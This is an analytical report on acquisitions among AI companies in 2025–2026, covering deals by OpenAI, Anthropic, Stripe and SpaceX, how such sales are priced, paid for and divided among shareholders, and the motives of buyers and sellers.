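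OpenAI's hardware purchases began with io, founded in 2024 by the former Apple designer Jony Ive and three others. In January 2026, Storyboard18 described io as the main exception among OpenAI's purchases, because it still had its own product plans. In September, OpenAI reportedly paid more than $300 million for Glass Imaging, which uses AI to improve photographs. Privsource expects Glass Imaging's engineers to help OpenAI move into consumer devices. Camera software would be a sensible purchase for that purpose, because a device that has to recognize what is in front of it needs a good camera, and a small device has little room for a large lens.

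The oddest purchase is OpenAI's acquisition of TBPN, a live technology and business show hosted by Jordi Hays and John Coogan. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told staff that TBPN was one of the places where people discussed AI every day, and linked the purchase to how the company communicates (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) describes the purchase more bluntly, as part of an effort to shape public conversation about AI.

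TBPN is supposed to keep its editorial independence, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether it does, because hosts can avoid a subject without anyone telling them to.

### Anthropic, Cohere and Databricks

Anthropic has bought fewer companies than OpenAI but for similar purposes. In August 2025, it hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a London startup whose software helped businesses test and improve their AI products. It did not buy Humanloop's technology, so the deal resembles the one OpenAI made with Convogo.

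In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a free, open-source program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already relied on Bun, just as Codex relied on Pierre's libraries. Buying an open-source project lets a company make sure it is maintained. If Bun's developers had run out of money or lost interest, Anthropic would have had to take over the work or switch to another program. Bun does not depend on AI, so its purchase does not meet this report's definition of one AI startup buying another.

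Vercept, which Anthropic bought in February 2026, was clearly an AI startup. Its agent operated a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so the deal is Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's purchase of Sky. It is also the only one of these three deals made during the period counted, January to September 2026.

Anthropic also made a cybersecurity acquisition in October 2026, as did Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses. Both deals came too late to be among the 195 acquisitions counted in this report. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 cybersecurity deals announced that month and names both companies among the significant buyers. OpenAI had announced its purchase of Promptfoo in March, so three developers of language models made security deals within eight months. Security matters more to them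 now that their agents can read customers' files, run programs and use passwords.

Cohere had also bought Ottogrid, a startup that automated market research, in 2025. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, so it has less use than OpenAI for consumer apps such as Roi or NextSlide.

Databricks buys more often than either company, but it is debatable whether it counts as an AI startup. It began in 2013, years before language models were widely known, by helping businesses store and analyze large amounts of data. Customers can now also use it to build AI agents that draw on their own data, so whether its main product relies on AI depends partly on how each customer uses it.

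It is also unclear whether some of the companies Databricks bought count as AI startups. MosaicML, bought in 2023, clearly does, because it helped companies train their own AI models. Neon, bought in 2025, sells a database. Databricks justified that deal by saying that AI agents were creating most of the new databases on Neon, but the product was an ordinary kind of database that a person could use just as well. Tecton, also bought in 2025, falls in between, because its software supplies AI models with up-to-date data.

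Depending on how strict the classifier is, it could exclude Databricks or count nearly all of its acquisitions. Databricks buys companies so often that this decision could noticeably change the number of deals per buyer.

### Specialist companies

Specialist companies use AI for one industry or one kind of task. They usually get little press coverage outside their field, but they appear throughout lists of recent deals. The following purchases appear in Privsource's list for September 2026.

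| Buyer | What the buyer sells | Company bought | What the purchase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt.new | AI coding tool | Dokai | Agents that work inside a customer's existing software |
| Superhuman | Email, documents and AI agents | Fathom | Meeting notes and summaries |
| fal | Access to image and video models | Lucent | An agent for creative work, and its two founders |
| 73 Strings | Valuation software for investment firms | Callisto | Agents that analyze private companies |
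| Endra | AI for electrical engineering | Planlabs | AI for mechanical engineering |
| Lexroom | AI for lawyers | Query Juriste and Praven Intelekt | Business in France and Bulgaria |
| Searchable | Software that helps brands appear in AI answers | Meridian Tech | Customers and a base in the United States |
| Statecraft | AI for American federal agencies | Daybreak | Staff and contracts in the same market |

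Most of these buyers were adding products related to what they already sold. For example, an engineer who designs a building's electrical system has to work around its pipes and air ducts, so Endra's customers may well want software that handles both. Superhuman's purchase follows similar reasoning, because people often leave a meeting with emails to write and documents to change.

Lexroom used acquisition to expand into other countries. A legal tool trained on one country's statutes and court decisions may be of little use in another, whereas a French company already has the French legal material, as well as customers and staff who know the local system. Searchable wanted more business in the United States and planned to move Meridian's customers to its own platform, which is closer to buying a competitor's customer list than to buying a technology. Searchable paid a seven-figure sum, at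 most a few percent of what OpenAI reportedly paid for Glass Imaging.

Some of these buyers are arguably not AI startups. Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, began selling writing software in 2009. Like Databricks, it has put AI at the center of a business much older than the current AI boom. fal and Bolt.new, by contrast, could hardly exist without AI models.

Clio, a legal software company founded in 2008, has the same problem as Superhuman. Law firms and courts work on the same cases but buy different software, and Clio wanted to sell to both. On September 30, 2026, one day after the count closed, it announced that it was buying Learned Hand, which makes an AI workspace for judges and their clerks. Clio will add Learned Hand to its existing business with courts, according to Privsource.

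In voice AI, companies have been buying startups that make neighboring parts of the same system. A typical voice agent has to carry a caller's speech over the internet, convert it to text, get a reply from a language model and turn that reply into speech. It has to do all this in about a second, or the conversation feels unnatural. Every step can add delay, particularly when a different company supplies each one.

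Deepgram, which sells software that turns speech into text and text into speech, bought Daily. Daily carries live audio and video over the internet and created a widely used open-source tool for connecting the parts of a voice agent. The purchase gives Deepgram more control over the whole process of running a voice agent, including the delays.

Inworld's purchase of Ultravox, a platform on which developers build agents for live conversations, was announced on October 1, 2026. Inworld began with AI characters for video games and now sells voice AI more widely. It wants Ultravox's team to speed up work on speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and answer in speech. Such models can respond faster and can pick up tone of voice, which a written transcript loses. Ultravox's staff will continue to develop the platform, according to Privsource.

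### Model developers and specialists compared

OpenAI buys companies in a much wider range of fields than any specialist in the September list. In 2026 alone, it bought companies working on medical records, presentations, cameras, drug development and travel. ChatGPT and Codex are general products, so almost any useful software could become part of one of them, while a specialist like Endra would have little reason to buy a travel company.

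The two groups also tend to want different things from the companies they buy. OpenAI had far more users than NextSlide or Sky could have brought it, so it mainly wanted their people and technology. Specialists more often want customers, a local office or a product to sell alongside their own. Northslope is a partial exception among OpenAI's purchases because it lets OpenAI serve many more business customers at once. Among the specialists, fal's purchase of Lucent looks more like one of OpenAI's because two founders joined fal.

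This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Small buyers usually describe a purchase as growth because that is what their customers and investors want to hear, and Privsource's short descriptions seem to follow the companies' announcements closely. A few of these deals could be rescues of startups that had run out of money. OpenAI has less need to show that it is growing, so it can say openly that it wanted a team.

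Model developers also seem more willing than specialists to buy software that does not depend on AI, such as Astral's and Bun's, because the developers' agents need it to do their work. The specialists in the September list mostly bought companies that sell AI products. A strict count of AI startups buying AI startups is therefore more likely to leave out a model developer's purchase than a specialist's.

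OpenAI and Anthropic account for a small part of the 195 acquisitions, even if all their purchases are included. OpenAI made 12 or 13 and Privsource lists four by Anthropic, for a total of 16 or 17, less than a tenth. Privsource misses some deals, but even if the two companies had made twice as many, other companies would have made more than 160 of the purchases.

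## How one startup pays for another

Private companies seldom publish their acquisition contracts, so the clearest view of a large AI deal comes from a listed buyer. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and, a few days later, signed an agreement to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. It had to file the terms with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A $30 million purchase needs far less paperwork but goes through much the same steps.

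### From first offer to closing

The two sides start with a rough price. If the startup has steady sales, they can compare it with similar companies. Cursor was bringing in about $2.6 billion a year from business customers, and SpaceX paid about 23 times that, as Nordqvist (2026) calculated in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. A startup with no sales is harder to price, so they may look at its last funding round, what similar teams have sold for, or what the buyer would spend to hire the people one by one.

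The buyer and seller then usually sign a letter of intent, a few pages that state the price, the form of payment and the main conditions. Most of the letter is not binding, but the seller's promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a month or two usually is. That promise can hurt a startup that is short of money, because the buyer can find a problem weeks later and ask for a lower price when the other bidders have gone.

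Cursor had better protection than most sellers. On April 19, 2026, it gave SpaceX an exclusive option to buy the company, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026) reports that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion instead. In the meantime the two companies trained models together, so SpaceX saw the team at work before committing to buy.

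Before signing a final agreement, the buyer examines the startup in detail, which is called due diligence. It checks who owns the shares, whether every programmer signed over the rights to their code, what the company owes, and whether large customers can cancel if the owner changes. With an AI startup, it also needs to know where the training data came from. A seller who will receive the buyer's shares has good reason to examine the buyer just as closely, but a ten-person startup selling to OpenAI has little power to insist on this.

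The buyer also considers how much cash the startup has, because it will own that cash after the deal. Anysphere had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January 2026. If it still had that money in August, SpaceX in effect paid about $57 billion for the rest of the business. In a smaller deal, a buyer that pays $30 million for a startup with $5 million left from its last round in effect pays $25 million.

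After the two sides sign a binding agreement, the buyer usually does not own the startup until the agreement's conditions for closing are met. The startup's shareholders have to approve the sale, regulators may have to clear it, and certain engineers may have to accept jobs with the buyer. In an acqui-hire, the condition about engineers matters most because the buyer wants the company mainly for its staff.

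At closing, the buyer pays and takes ownership. SpaceX and Cursor signed their deal on June 16 and closed it on August 14. Two small companies that need no outside approval can sign and close on the same day. The buyer often holds back part of the price, commonly around a tenth, for about a year in case something the seller said turns out to be false.

### Cash, shares or a mix

A buyer that pays in stock creates new shares and gives them to the seller's shareholders. It spends no cash, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. In a $100 million purchase, the seller's shareholders receive about 0.1% of a buyer worth $100 billion, but only 0.01% of one worth $1 trillion.

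In 2026, Anthropic paid just over $400 million, all in stock, for Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup with fewer than ten employees, Privsource reports. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The purchase price was about 0.1% of the February valuation and about 0.04% of the May valuation.

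These percentages make paying in stock look cheaper than it is. A hundredth of a percent of a company valued at $1 trillion is $100 million, and if that valuation is right, the existing shareholders have given up $100 million. The buyer gets a bargain only if its valuation is too high. OpenAI's would be too high at $1.43 trillion, for example, if PitchBook's lower estimate is right.

Stock becomes an expensive way to pay if the buyer's valuation later rises, as it did after OpenAI's two largest purchases of 2025. OpenAI bought io for $6.5 billion and Statsig for $1.1 billion, according to Stan. News reports at the time described both as all-stock deals, and investors then valued OpenAI at about $300 billion. OpenAI already owned about 23% of io, so it had to issue only about $5 billion in new shares for the rest.

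| Purchase | New OpenAI shares | Share of OpenAI at $300 billion | Share of OpenAI at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| io | about $5 billion | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Statsig | $1.1 billion | 0.37% | 0.13% |

By June 2026, OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI had waited until then and paid the same prices in stock, it would have given up about a third as much equity. Statsig's owners could have held stock worth up to $3.1 billion on paper by then, though the true figure is lower because OpenAI had issued more shares to new investors. Paying them in cash would have cost OpenAI $1.1 billion.

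Payment in stock also makes some common statistics misleading. Voronoi's *Record-breaking private company M&A* calls io the largest purchase of one private company by another up to that time, and says that OpenAI had spent over 15% of all the funding it had raised on acquisitions within two years. But OpenAI paid in shares for io and Statsig, which account for most of what it is known to have paid, so little of the money it had raised went to the sellers.

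One reason a company might pay in stock, even if it expects to grow, is to save cash, particularly if it needs enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic had signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But by the autumn Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and $400 million is about 0.3% of that.

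Two other reasons probably matter more for a deal like Coefficient Bio. Shares that people receive over several years give them a reason to stay and to care how the buyer does. American sellers can also often postpone tax on shares if the deal meets certain conditions, but they owe tax on cash straight away.

Many buyers offer a mix of cash and shares. In a $30 million deal, $12 million in cash might cover the sellers' taxes and satisfy an investor whose fund is about to close, while $18 million in shares could give the founders a large stake in the buyer.

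### What the seller risks

If a seller takes $30 million in the buyer's shares at a $1 trillion valuation, and investors value the buyer at $400 billion in the next round, those shares are then worth $12 million. The seller may be unable to get even that much in cash if the buyer never goes public and never arranges for shareholders to sell their shares.

The stated value can also be too high from the start. It is based on the price investors paid for preferred shares, but a seller usually receives common shares, which lack the extra rights of preferred shares. If the buyer later has to sell itself cheaply, its investors collect their liquidation preferences before the founders it bought out receive anything.

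The buyer's value can change between signing and closing. The parties can fix the number of shares, so the seller gains or loses as that value changes, or they can fix the dollar value and work out the number of shares at the end. SpaceX and Cursor fixed the dollar value. When they announced the deal, SpaceX's shares had climbed more than 56% above their $135 offer price, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). At the resulting price of about $210, $60 billion would have bought about 286 million shares.

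The agreement used SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before closing, and by then the price had fallen. Nordqvist reports that SpaceX allocated about 391 million shares for Anysphere's stock and vested awards alone. The average price cannot have been above about $153, or those shares would have been worth more than the whole $60 billion. Because of the fall, SpaceX's existing shareholders gave up about 3% of the company, when 2.2% would have been enough in June. Cursor's former owners bore any further fall from August 14 on.

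A private buyer has no daily share price to average, so the parties normally use the price from its last funding round, which can be months old. A startup that agreed in April 2026 to accept a fixed number of Anthropic shares would have seen their paper value more than double in May. If a buyer's next round instead sets a lower price, the shares lose value, and the seller has no market in which to sell them beforehand.

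Sellers can ask for protection, such as extra shares if the next funding round is at a lower price, or a place in any share sale that the buyer arranges for its employees. A stock market listing helps more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gives an expected price of $70 to $78 per share and states that no public market for its Class A shares existed before the offering. Once the shares were trading, anyone who had sold a startup to Anthropic for stock would be able to look up what that stock was worth. They might still have to wait to sell, because companies usually stop existing shareholders from selling for up to six months after a listing.

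Prices in company filings can look more certain than they are. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so no independent buyer and seller negotiated the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the merger as a deal between companies under common control and restates SpaceX's earlier accounts to include xAI's results. By contrast, SpaceX expected to record most of the $60 billion price of Cursor as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the fair value of the assets it can identify. The assets of Anysphere, Cursor's maker, exceeded its debts by only about $2.6 billion in January, so nearly all of the price was for things that did not appear in its accounts, such as its customers, its reputation and the abilities of its staff.

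### A $30 million sale, worked through

Suppose a startup has raised $20 million from investors, who own 40% of it. Its two founders own another 40%, and its current and former employees own the remaining 20%. The investors have a one-times liquidation preference, which entitles them to their $20 million before the other shareholders receive anything if the startup is sold. They can instead convert their shares to common shares and take 40% of the proceeds. They will choose whichever pays more.

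A buyer offers $30 million but reserves $10 million for the people it wants to keep, with $3 million for each founder and $500,000 for each of eight engineers. That leaves $20 million for the shareholders. The investors would receive $8 million if they converted to common shares, so they use their preference to take the full $20 million, and the common shareholders get nothing.

The investors get their money back after several years, without a profit. Each founder will get $3 million and each of the eight engineers $500,000, if they stay. A ninth engineer, who owns 0.5% of the company but whom the buyer does not want, gets nothing. A former employee who spent savings on shares when leaving also gets nothing.

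The table shows what happens at other prices if the buyer always reserves the same $10 million. It leaves out taxes, legal fees, money held back, and what employees pay to turn their options into shares.

| Price | Left for shareholders | Investors | Founders, for their shares | Employees, for their shares | An employee with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
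| $30 million | $20 million | $20 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $40 million | $30 million | $20 million | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | $83,000 |
| $60 million | $50 million | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million | $250,000 |
| $100 million | $90 million | $36 million | $36 million | $18 million | $450,000 |

The investors receive the same amount at any price between $30 million and $60 million. Above $60 million, 40% of the proceeds is worth more than their preference, so they convert. An investor on the board therefore has little reason to risk losing a $30 million offer by holding out for $50 million, but the founders would receive two-thirds of every extra dollar.

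The price also affects who pays for the retention money. If the buyer spent the whole $30 million on the shares, the investors would still get $20 million, the founders $6.7 million and the employees $3.3 million. Reserving $10 million therefore takes money only from the common shareholders and gives it to the ten people who stay. At a price of $20 million, the same reserve comes entirely out of the investors' share, because without it they would get the whole price and recover their full investment.

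Some investors hold participating preferred shares, which let them take their preference and then a share of what remains. In the $60 million sale, such investors would receive $20 million plus 40% of the other $30 million, or $32 million. The founders would get $12 million instead of $20 million.

Payment in stock adds another uncertainty, which is how much the buyer's shares are really worth. The investors might receive $20 million in shares that are really worth $14 million, and so lose 30% of their investment even though they have recovered it on paper.

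### Vesting, retention pay and later targets

Startup employees usually earn their shares over about four years, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave early. In a sale, the buyer can replace unvested shares with its own, pay for them at once or cancel them. When SpaceX bought Cursor, it replaced them. It took over about 29.1 million unvested stock units, which become shares once the holder has worked long enough, and 44.4 million options to buy shares at a set price. Cursor's staff kept their vesting schedules and had to stay at SpaceX to complete them.

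Buyers often ask more of founders, who may have to stay on to re-earn shares they fully earned years ago. A founder who is due $6 million might get $2 million at closing and the rest over three years, losing whatever is still unpaid if they resign.

Retention pay is cash or stock, separate from the price of any shares, that the buyer promises to chosen employees if they are still there on certain dates. They don't need to have owned any of the startup to receive it. In the United States, retention pay is generally taxed as wages, while profit on shares is often taxed at a lower rate, so a founder offered $3 million either way would usually prefer to be paid for the shares.

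An earn-out is a further payment that depends on meeting later targets, and it normally goes to all the former shareholders. It helps when the two sides disagree about the startup's prospects. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*, from a law firm that advises on such deals, reports that AI companies increasingly use earn-outs and other terms tied to performance, including a model's quality, reliability or safety. Suppose the buyer in the $30 million sale had promised another $5 million if the product reached a sales target within two years. The investors would already have their $20 million, so the founders would share $3.3 million of the earn-out and the employees $1.7 million.

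An earn-out's weakness is that the buyer runs the product after the deal closes. The buyer can make the earn-out target impossible to meet by moving the engineers to other work, changing the price or shutting the product down. An earn-out based on sales therefore makes little sense in an acqui-hire, where the buyer may plan to shut the product down within weeks.

### Why acqui-hires favor the staff who stay

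A company that wants a startup's engineers could hire them directly and pay the shareholders nothing. The shareholders have some leverage, because the startup owns its code, investors can often block a sale, and founders who abandon their backers may struggle to raise money again. But the buyer has a limited amount to spend on the team, and money paid to former employees or early investors doesn't help persuade the engineers to join.

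The founders have a conflict of interest, since they negotiate the price of everyone's shares and their own future pay with the same buyer, often in the same week. Moving $2 million from the price to retention costs the buyer nothing and may benefit the founders a great deal. The board has to approve the sale, so investors with board seats can object. Ordinary employees seldom have a seat and may not learn how the buyer divided the money until they are asked to sign.

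Investors can do well in these deals. Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, or more than $40 million per employee. That was probably enough to repay investors many times over, since a company with fewer than ten people is unlikely to have raised much by comparison. Investors do worst in small sales of startups that have raised a lot, where the price barely covers their liquidation preference even before the buyer sets anything aside for staff.

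A license-and-hire deal divides the money in a similar way, but shareholders are paid only if the startup passes the license fee on to them. Morrison Foerster cites Character.AI and the coding company Windsurf as startups that continued as separately funded companies. Their owners therefore also had to decide how much of the money to leave in the business for the employees who were not hired.

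## Why AI startups buy, and why others sell

Buying a whole company is an expensive way to get a product or a team. A buyer could often build the product itself or offer the engineers jobs, so it needs some reason to pay the shareholders as well. Most small deals leave little evidence of that reason beyond an announcement. Two large sales in the summer of 2026, of OpenRouter to Stripe and Cursor to SpaceX, show the motives on both sides unusually well. Neither is a clear case of one AI startup buying another, because Stripe is a payments company and SpaceX is listed.

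### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives businesses access to more than 400 AI models from over 80 providers through a single connection. Its software can choose a model for each request based on the difficulty of the task and on price, speed and reliability, according to Stripe. A customer might use a cheap model to sort its email and an expensive one to write code.

OpenRouter was three years old and growing fast. Its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $19 million at the end of 2025 to nearly $50 million in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, and to about $140 million by July, according to The Information. In May, Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG had led a $113 million Series B round that valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion and brought its total funding to more than $150 million.

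Two months later, The Information's *Startup OpenRouter Fields Multibillion-Dollar Takeover Interest* reported that companies were interested in buying OpenRouter. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Stripe was in talks to pay around $10 billion, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026). In *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups*, Lessin recalls bankers asking about a rumor that OpenRouter had attracted nine potential buyers, a record. Bankers earn fees from selling companies and benefit when people believe that competition among buyers is strong, so the number may be too high. The design company ZURB names Databricks as one of the losing bidders. The evidence is weak, but the claim is plausible because Databricks buys companies often.

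Stripe announced its purchase of OpenRouter on August 19 without publishing a price. Three days earlier, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) had put it above $7 billion. The New York Times reported $7.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for the founders, according to Payments Dive. Axios' *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026) gives more than $8 billion, mostly in stock. Even the lowest of these figures is 50 times OpenRouter's annualized revenue, while SpaceX paid about 23 times Cursor's.

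The investors who joined in May invested $113 million for about 8.7% of the company. If the price was $7.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for the founders on top of the payment for their shares, the shareholders would have divided $6 billion. The May investors' part would have been worth about $520 million after three months.

Much of that is in Stripe shares, however, and Stripe has told its investors that being private suits it best at a time like this. Axios took this to mean that a listing was on indefinite hold. OpenRouter's owners may have to wait for Stripe to arrange a sale of existing shares, as it did in February at a valuation of $159 billion.

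Stripe's interest in OpenRouter grew out of its existing business. Stripe told investors that 88% of the Forbes AI 50 companies, a list of prominent AI startups, were building on its platform. AI developers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Stripe had already bought Metronome, whose software bills customers by usage, and had released a token-billing tool with OpenRouter, whose payments it also handled. In its letter to investors, Stripe (2026) called OpenRouter its largest acquisition so far.

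Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* argues that Stripe was buying a control point, the place where companies choose, use and pay for AI models. Buying that position explains the price better than the software does. Ramp, a corporate card company, built its own router and launched it on the day Stripe announced the deal. Stripe could presumably have built one too, but it would have started without OpenRouter's customers or its connections to 80 providers.

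OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, said no single model would be best for every task, so developers needed a neutral way to manage them all. Neutrality seems to matter here because Stripe has no models of its own to favor. If OpenAI had bought OpenRouter, customers would have wondered whether it was favoring OpenAI's models.

Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing could become a commodity that customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If so, the summer of 2026 was a good time to sell. By October, investors were funding a growing group of competitors, including TrustedRouter, which had just closed its seed round, according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*. But a sale at $7 billion or more would attract imitators to almost any business, so the competitors' arrival is weak evidence that OpenRouter's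 owners foresaw them.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had investors willing to back it as an independent company. When SpaceX made its offer in April 2026, Anysphere was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, according to The Free Press Journal. SpaceX's price of $60 billion was 20% higher.

SpaceX's April option to buy Cursor fixed the price for months, so Cursor's owners could not ask for more if sales grew quickly. But if SpaceX chose only to "work together" (WTOP, 2026), Cursor would stay independent and receive $10 billion, more than all but a few startups have ever raised.

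PitchBook's *Late-Stage Company Research* was skeptical of SpaceX's proposal to buy Cursor, and four days after the option was agreed it published a note titled "$60 Billion More Reasons to Question the AI Thesis". SpaceX went ahead with the takeover days after its own stock market listing, which was the largest ever, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*.

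SpaceX wanted both Cursor's staff and its customers. SpaceX's AI division, xAI, was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and had lost dozens of engineers and data training staff, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. SpaceX emphasized Cursor's wide "distribution to expert software engineers". The customers probably account for more of the price. SpaceX could have replaced dozens of engineers for far less than $60 billion, even at AI researchers' high pay, but business customers who already spend $2.6 billion a year are harder to find.

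Cursor's main gain from the deal was access to SpaceX's enormous stock of chips. Cursor competed with Codex and Claude Code, whose owners develop their own models. To match them, it needed to train models too, which takes a lot of computing power. Anysphere held $2.7 billion in January, while OpenAI raised 45 times as much in a single round that quarter. Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026) also treats the additional computing power as Cursor's main gain.

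Cursor also bought other startups. It acquired Graphite, which makes code review tools, in December 2025, and announced its purchase of Firetiger on August 13, 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. SpaceX took ownership of Cursor the next day, which turned Cursor from a private AI startup into part of a listed company. If Cursor had announced the Firetiger deal a day later, a count like Crunchbase News's could have left it out.

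### The buyers' reasons, tested

Buyers often say that an acquisition will save time. This is most convincing when they are buying something that would take them a long time to build no matter how many programmers they have. Lexroom, for instance, would have needed a long time to find customers in France and Bulgaria by itself. The argument is weaker for NextSlide, which was about a year old when its sale became public. OpenAI had far more engineers and could surely have made its own presentation software in a few months. Coding agents make such software even faster to build, so saving time should matter less as a reason to buy ordinary software and more as a reason to buy customers, licenses and data.

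The team is the more likely reason for buying NextSlide, and a shortage of staff probably explains many small deals. But large AI companies get only a small part of their new staff through acquisitions. OpenAI grew from 4,500 employees in March 2026 to 8,000 in October, according to PitchBook. Northslope may have brought several hundred of those 3,500 people. If ten of OpenAI's other purchases brought a dozen people each, they supplied 120, or about 3% of the increase. A company that can recruit thousands of people in seven months presumably buys a startup to get particular people, or a team that already works well together.

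The prices support this. Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, which makes little sense as a recruitment cost unless Anthropic expected extraordinary work from fewer than ten people or also valued what they had already built. In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license technology and hire staff from Poolside, a developer of AI coding models. Nvidia did not buy the company itself, so it evidently saw most of the value in the technology and the staff.

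A buyer may want control of a tool it already relies on. This motive is easier to check, because outsiders can often see whether the buyer was using the tool. Anthropic used Bun in Claude Code before buying it, and OpenAI already used Pierre's libraries. Buying lets the buyer influence what the developers work on next. It does less to secure access, since anyone may keep using a released version of free software. This motive probably explains few of the 195 acquisitions, because many such tools, including Bun and Astral's, do not depend on AI.

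Some buyers need people who can sell AI systems or make them work inside a customer's business. OpenAI got such people by buying Northslope and Tomoro, and Anthropic's venture for business customers also bought a consultancy, according to The Information's *Stripe Takes OpenRouter*. These teams keep doing the same job for their new owners, whereas the makers of an online game changed jobs when they went to work on ChatGPT.

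In other deals, the buyer supplies the customers. Stripe already served most of the leading AI startups, and Atallah said that joining it would help OpenRouter reach every business. OpenAI could put Torch's medical software in front of far more people than Torch could have reached on its own. A product can therefore be worth much more to a large buyer than to its founders, and both can gain from a price that looks far too high for the startup's own sales.

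A buyer may also want to keep a startup away from a rival. This is the hardest motive to establish, because admitting it would invite trouble with competition authorities. The best available sign is that a rival wanted the same company, as several apparently did with OpenRouter. SpaceX's exclusive option kept other buyers away from Cursor between April and August, but exclusivity is common in ordinary deals, and SpaceX had plenty of uses of its own for Cursor. The motive is less likely when the startup is a team of four with a prototype, since a rival that missed out could usually find another team.

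### The sellers' reasons

Startup funding is plentiful in total, but many startups struggle to get it. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round, while all other startups in the world raised $163.5 billion combined. Walker reported a median Series A round of $14.4 million for 2026, so OpenAI's round would have paid for about 8,500 of them. Carta's customers raised only 4,859 new rounds of all kinds in 2025.

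Many investors who will put billions into OpenAI have no interest in a company with ten employees and would otherwise have bought something else, so not all of OpenAI's funding came at the expense of smaller startups. Still, concentrated funding encourages acquisitions by giving a few companies the means to buy, as when OpenAI gave its deployment arm $4 billion for acquisitions, and by leaving many founders unsure where their next round will come from. A buyer with a high valuation may also see its own stock as a cheap way to pay.

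High valuations can make the next round harder to raise. Walker's median Series A valuation was $80 million, and the median Series B round was $25 million at a valuation of $191 million, including the new money. To raise that Series B, a typical Series A company has to persuade new investors that its existing business is worth $166 million, about twice its previous valuation. A company that has grown by only a third may be healthy and still fail to do so.

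Suppose a buyer then offers that company $80 million. The Series A investors would get back the $14.4 million they put in, the seed investors would make a good profit, and the founders could become rich. The alternative might be a round at a lower price, or no round. The founders may still believe the company will be worth $500 million one day, but most of their wealth is in it. Their investors own parts of many companies and can wait more easily.

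Founders also have to worry about competition from the companies that make the models. A startup might use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic in an app that turns notes into slides. If the model's developer adds the same feature to its chatbot at no extra charge, the startup's app has to be much better to keep its customers. The developer is then both the startup's most dangerous competitor and one of its most likely buyers, which weakens the founders' bargaining position. They may get better terms if they sell before the developer adds the feature.

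The danger is serious for presentation software, because people already write and plan in ChatGPT. It is smaller for Endra's tools for electrical engineers, which require specialist knowledge and have fewer potential users. The threat to OpenRouter came from companies such as Ramp rather than from model developers, which have little reason to help their customers switch to cheaper models.

Computing costs push some startups toward a sale, chiefly those that train their own models. Even OpenAI spent $2.84 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook, and it can raise money more easily than almost anyone. A smaller developer with the same ratio would constantly need new investors. Joining a company that owns the chips removes much of that problem, as it did for Cursor. But costs cannot have been the main reason for OpenRouter's sale, because The Information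 describes its costs as relatively low.

Investors also have reason to want a sale, because a venture fund eventually has to return money to its backers, and rising valuations alone do not do that. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in both Cursor and OpenRouter, stood to receive more than $8 billion from the two sales, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. The SpaceX shares are the more useful part for repaying backers because they trade on a stock exchange.

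### Sale or stock market listing

PitchBook argued in its third-quarter note on the OpenRouter deal that acquisitions beat listings as an exit for AI companies. A company preparing to list spends months producing audited accounts, explaining its business in public and persuading many investors to buy its shares. Those investors would have valued OpenRouter mainly on its own prospects. In a sale, OpenRouter had to persuade only Stripe, which could also count what OpenRouter might add to Stripe's business.

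In October, PitchBook cited two more examples, Nvidia's talks with Reflection and Amazon's with Decart. Both startups develop AI models. Nvidia sells computing chips and Amazon rents out computing power, so a developer that joined either company would be joining one of its largest suppliers. Both deals were still only in talks at the time, so they are weaker evidence than completed sales.

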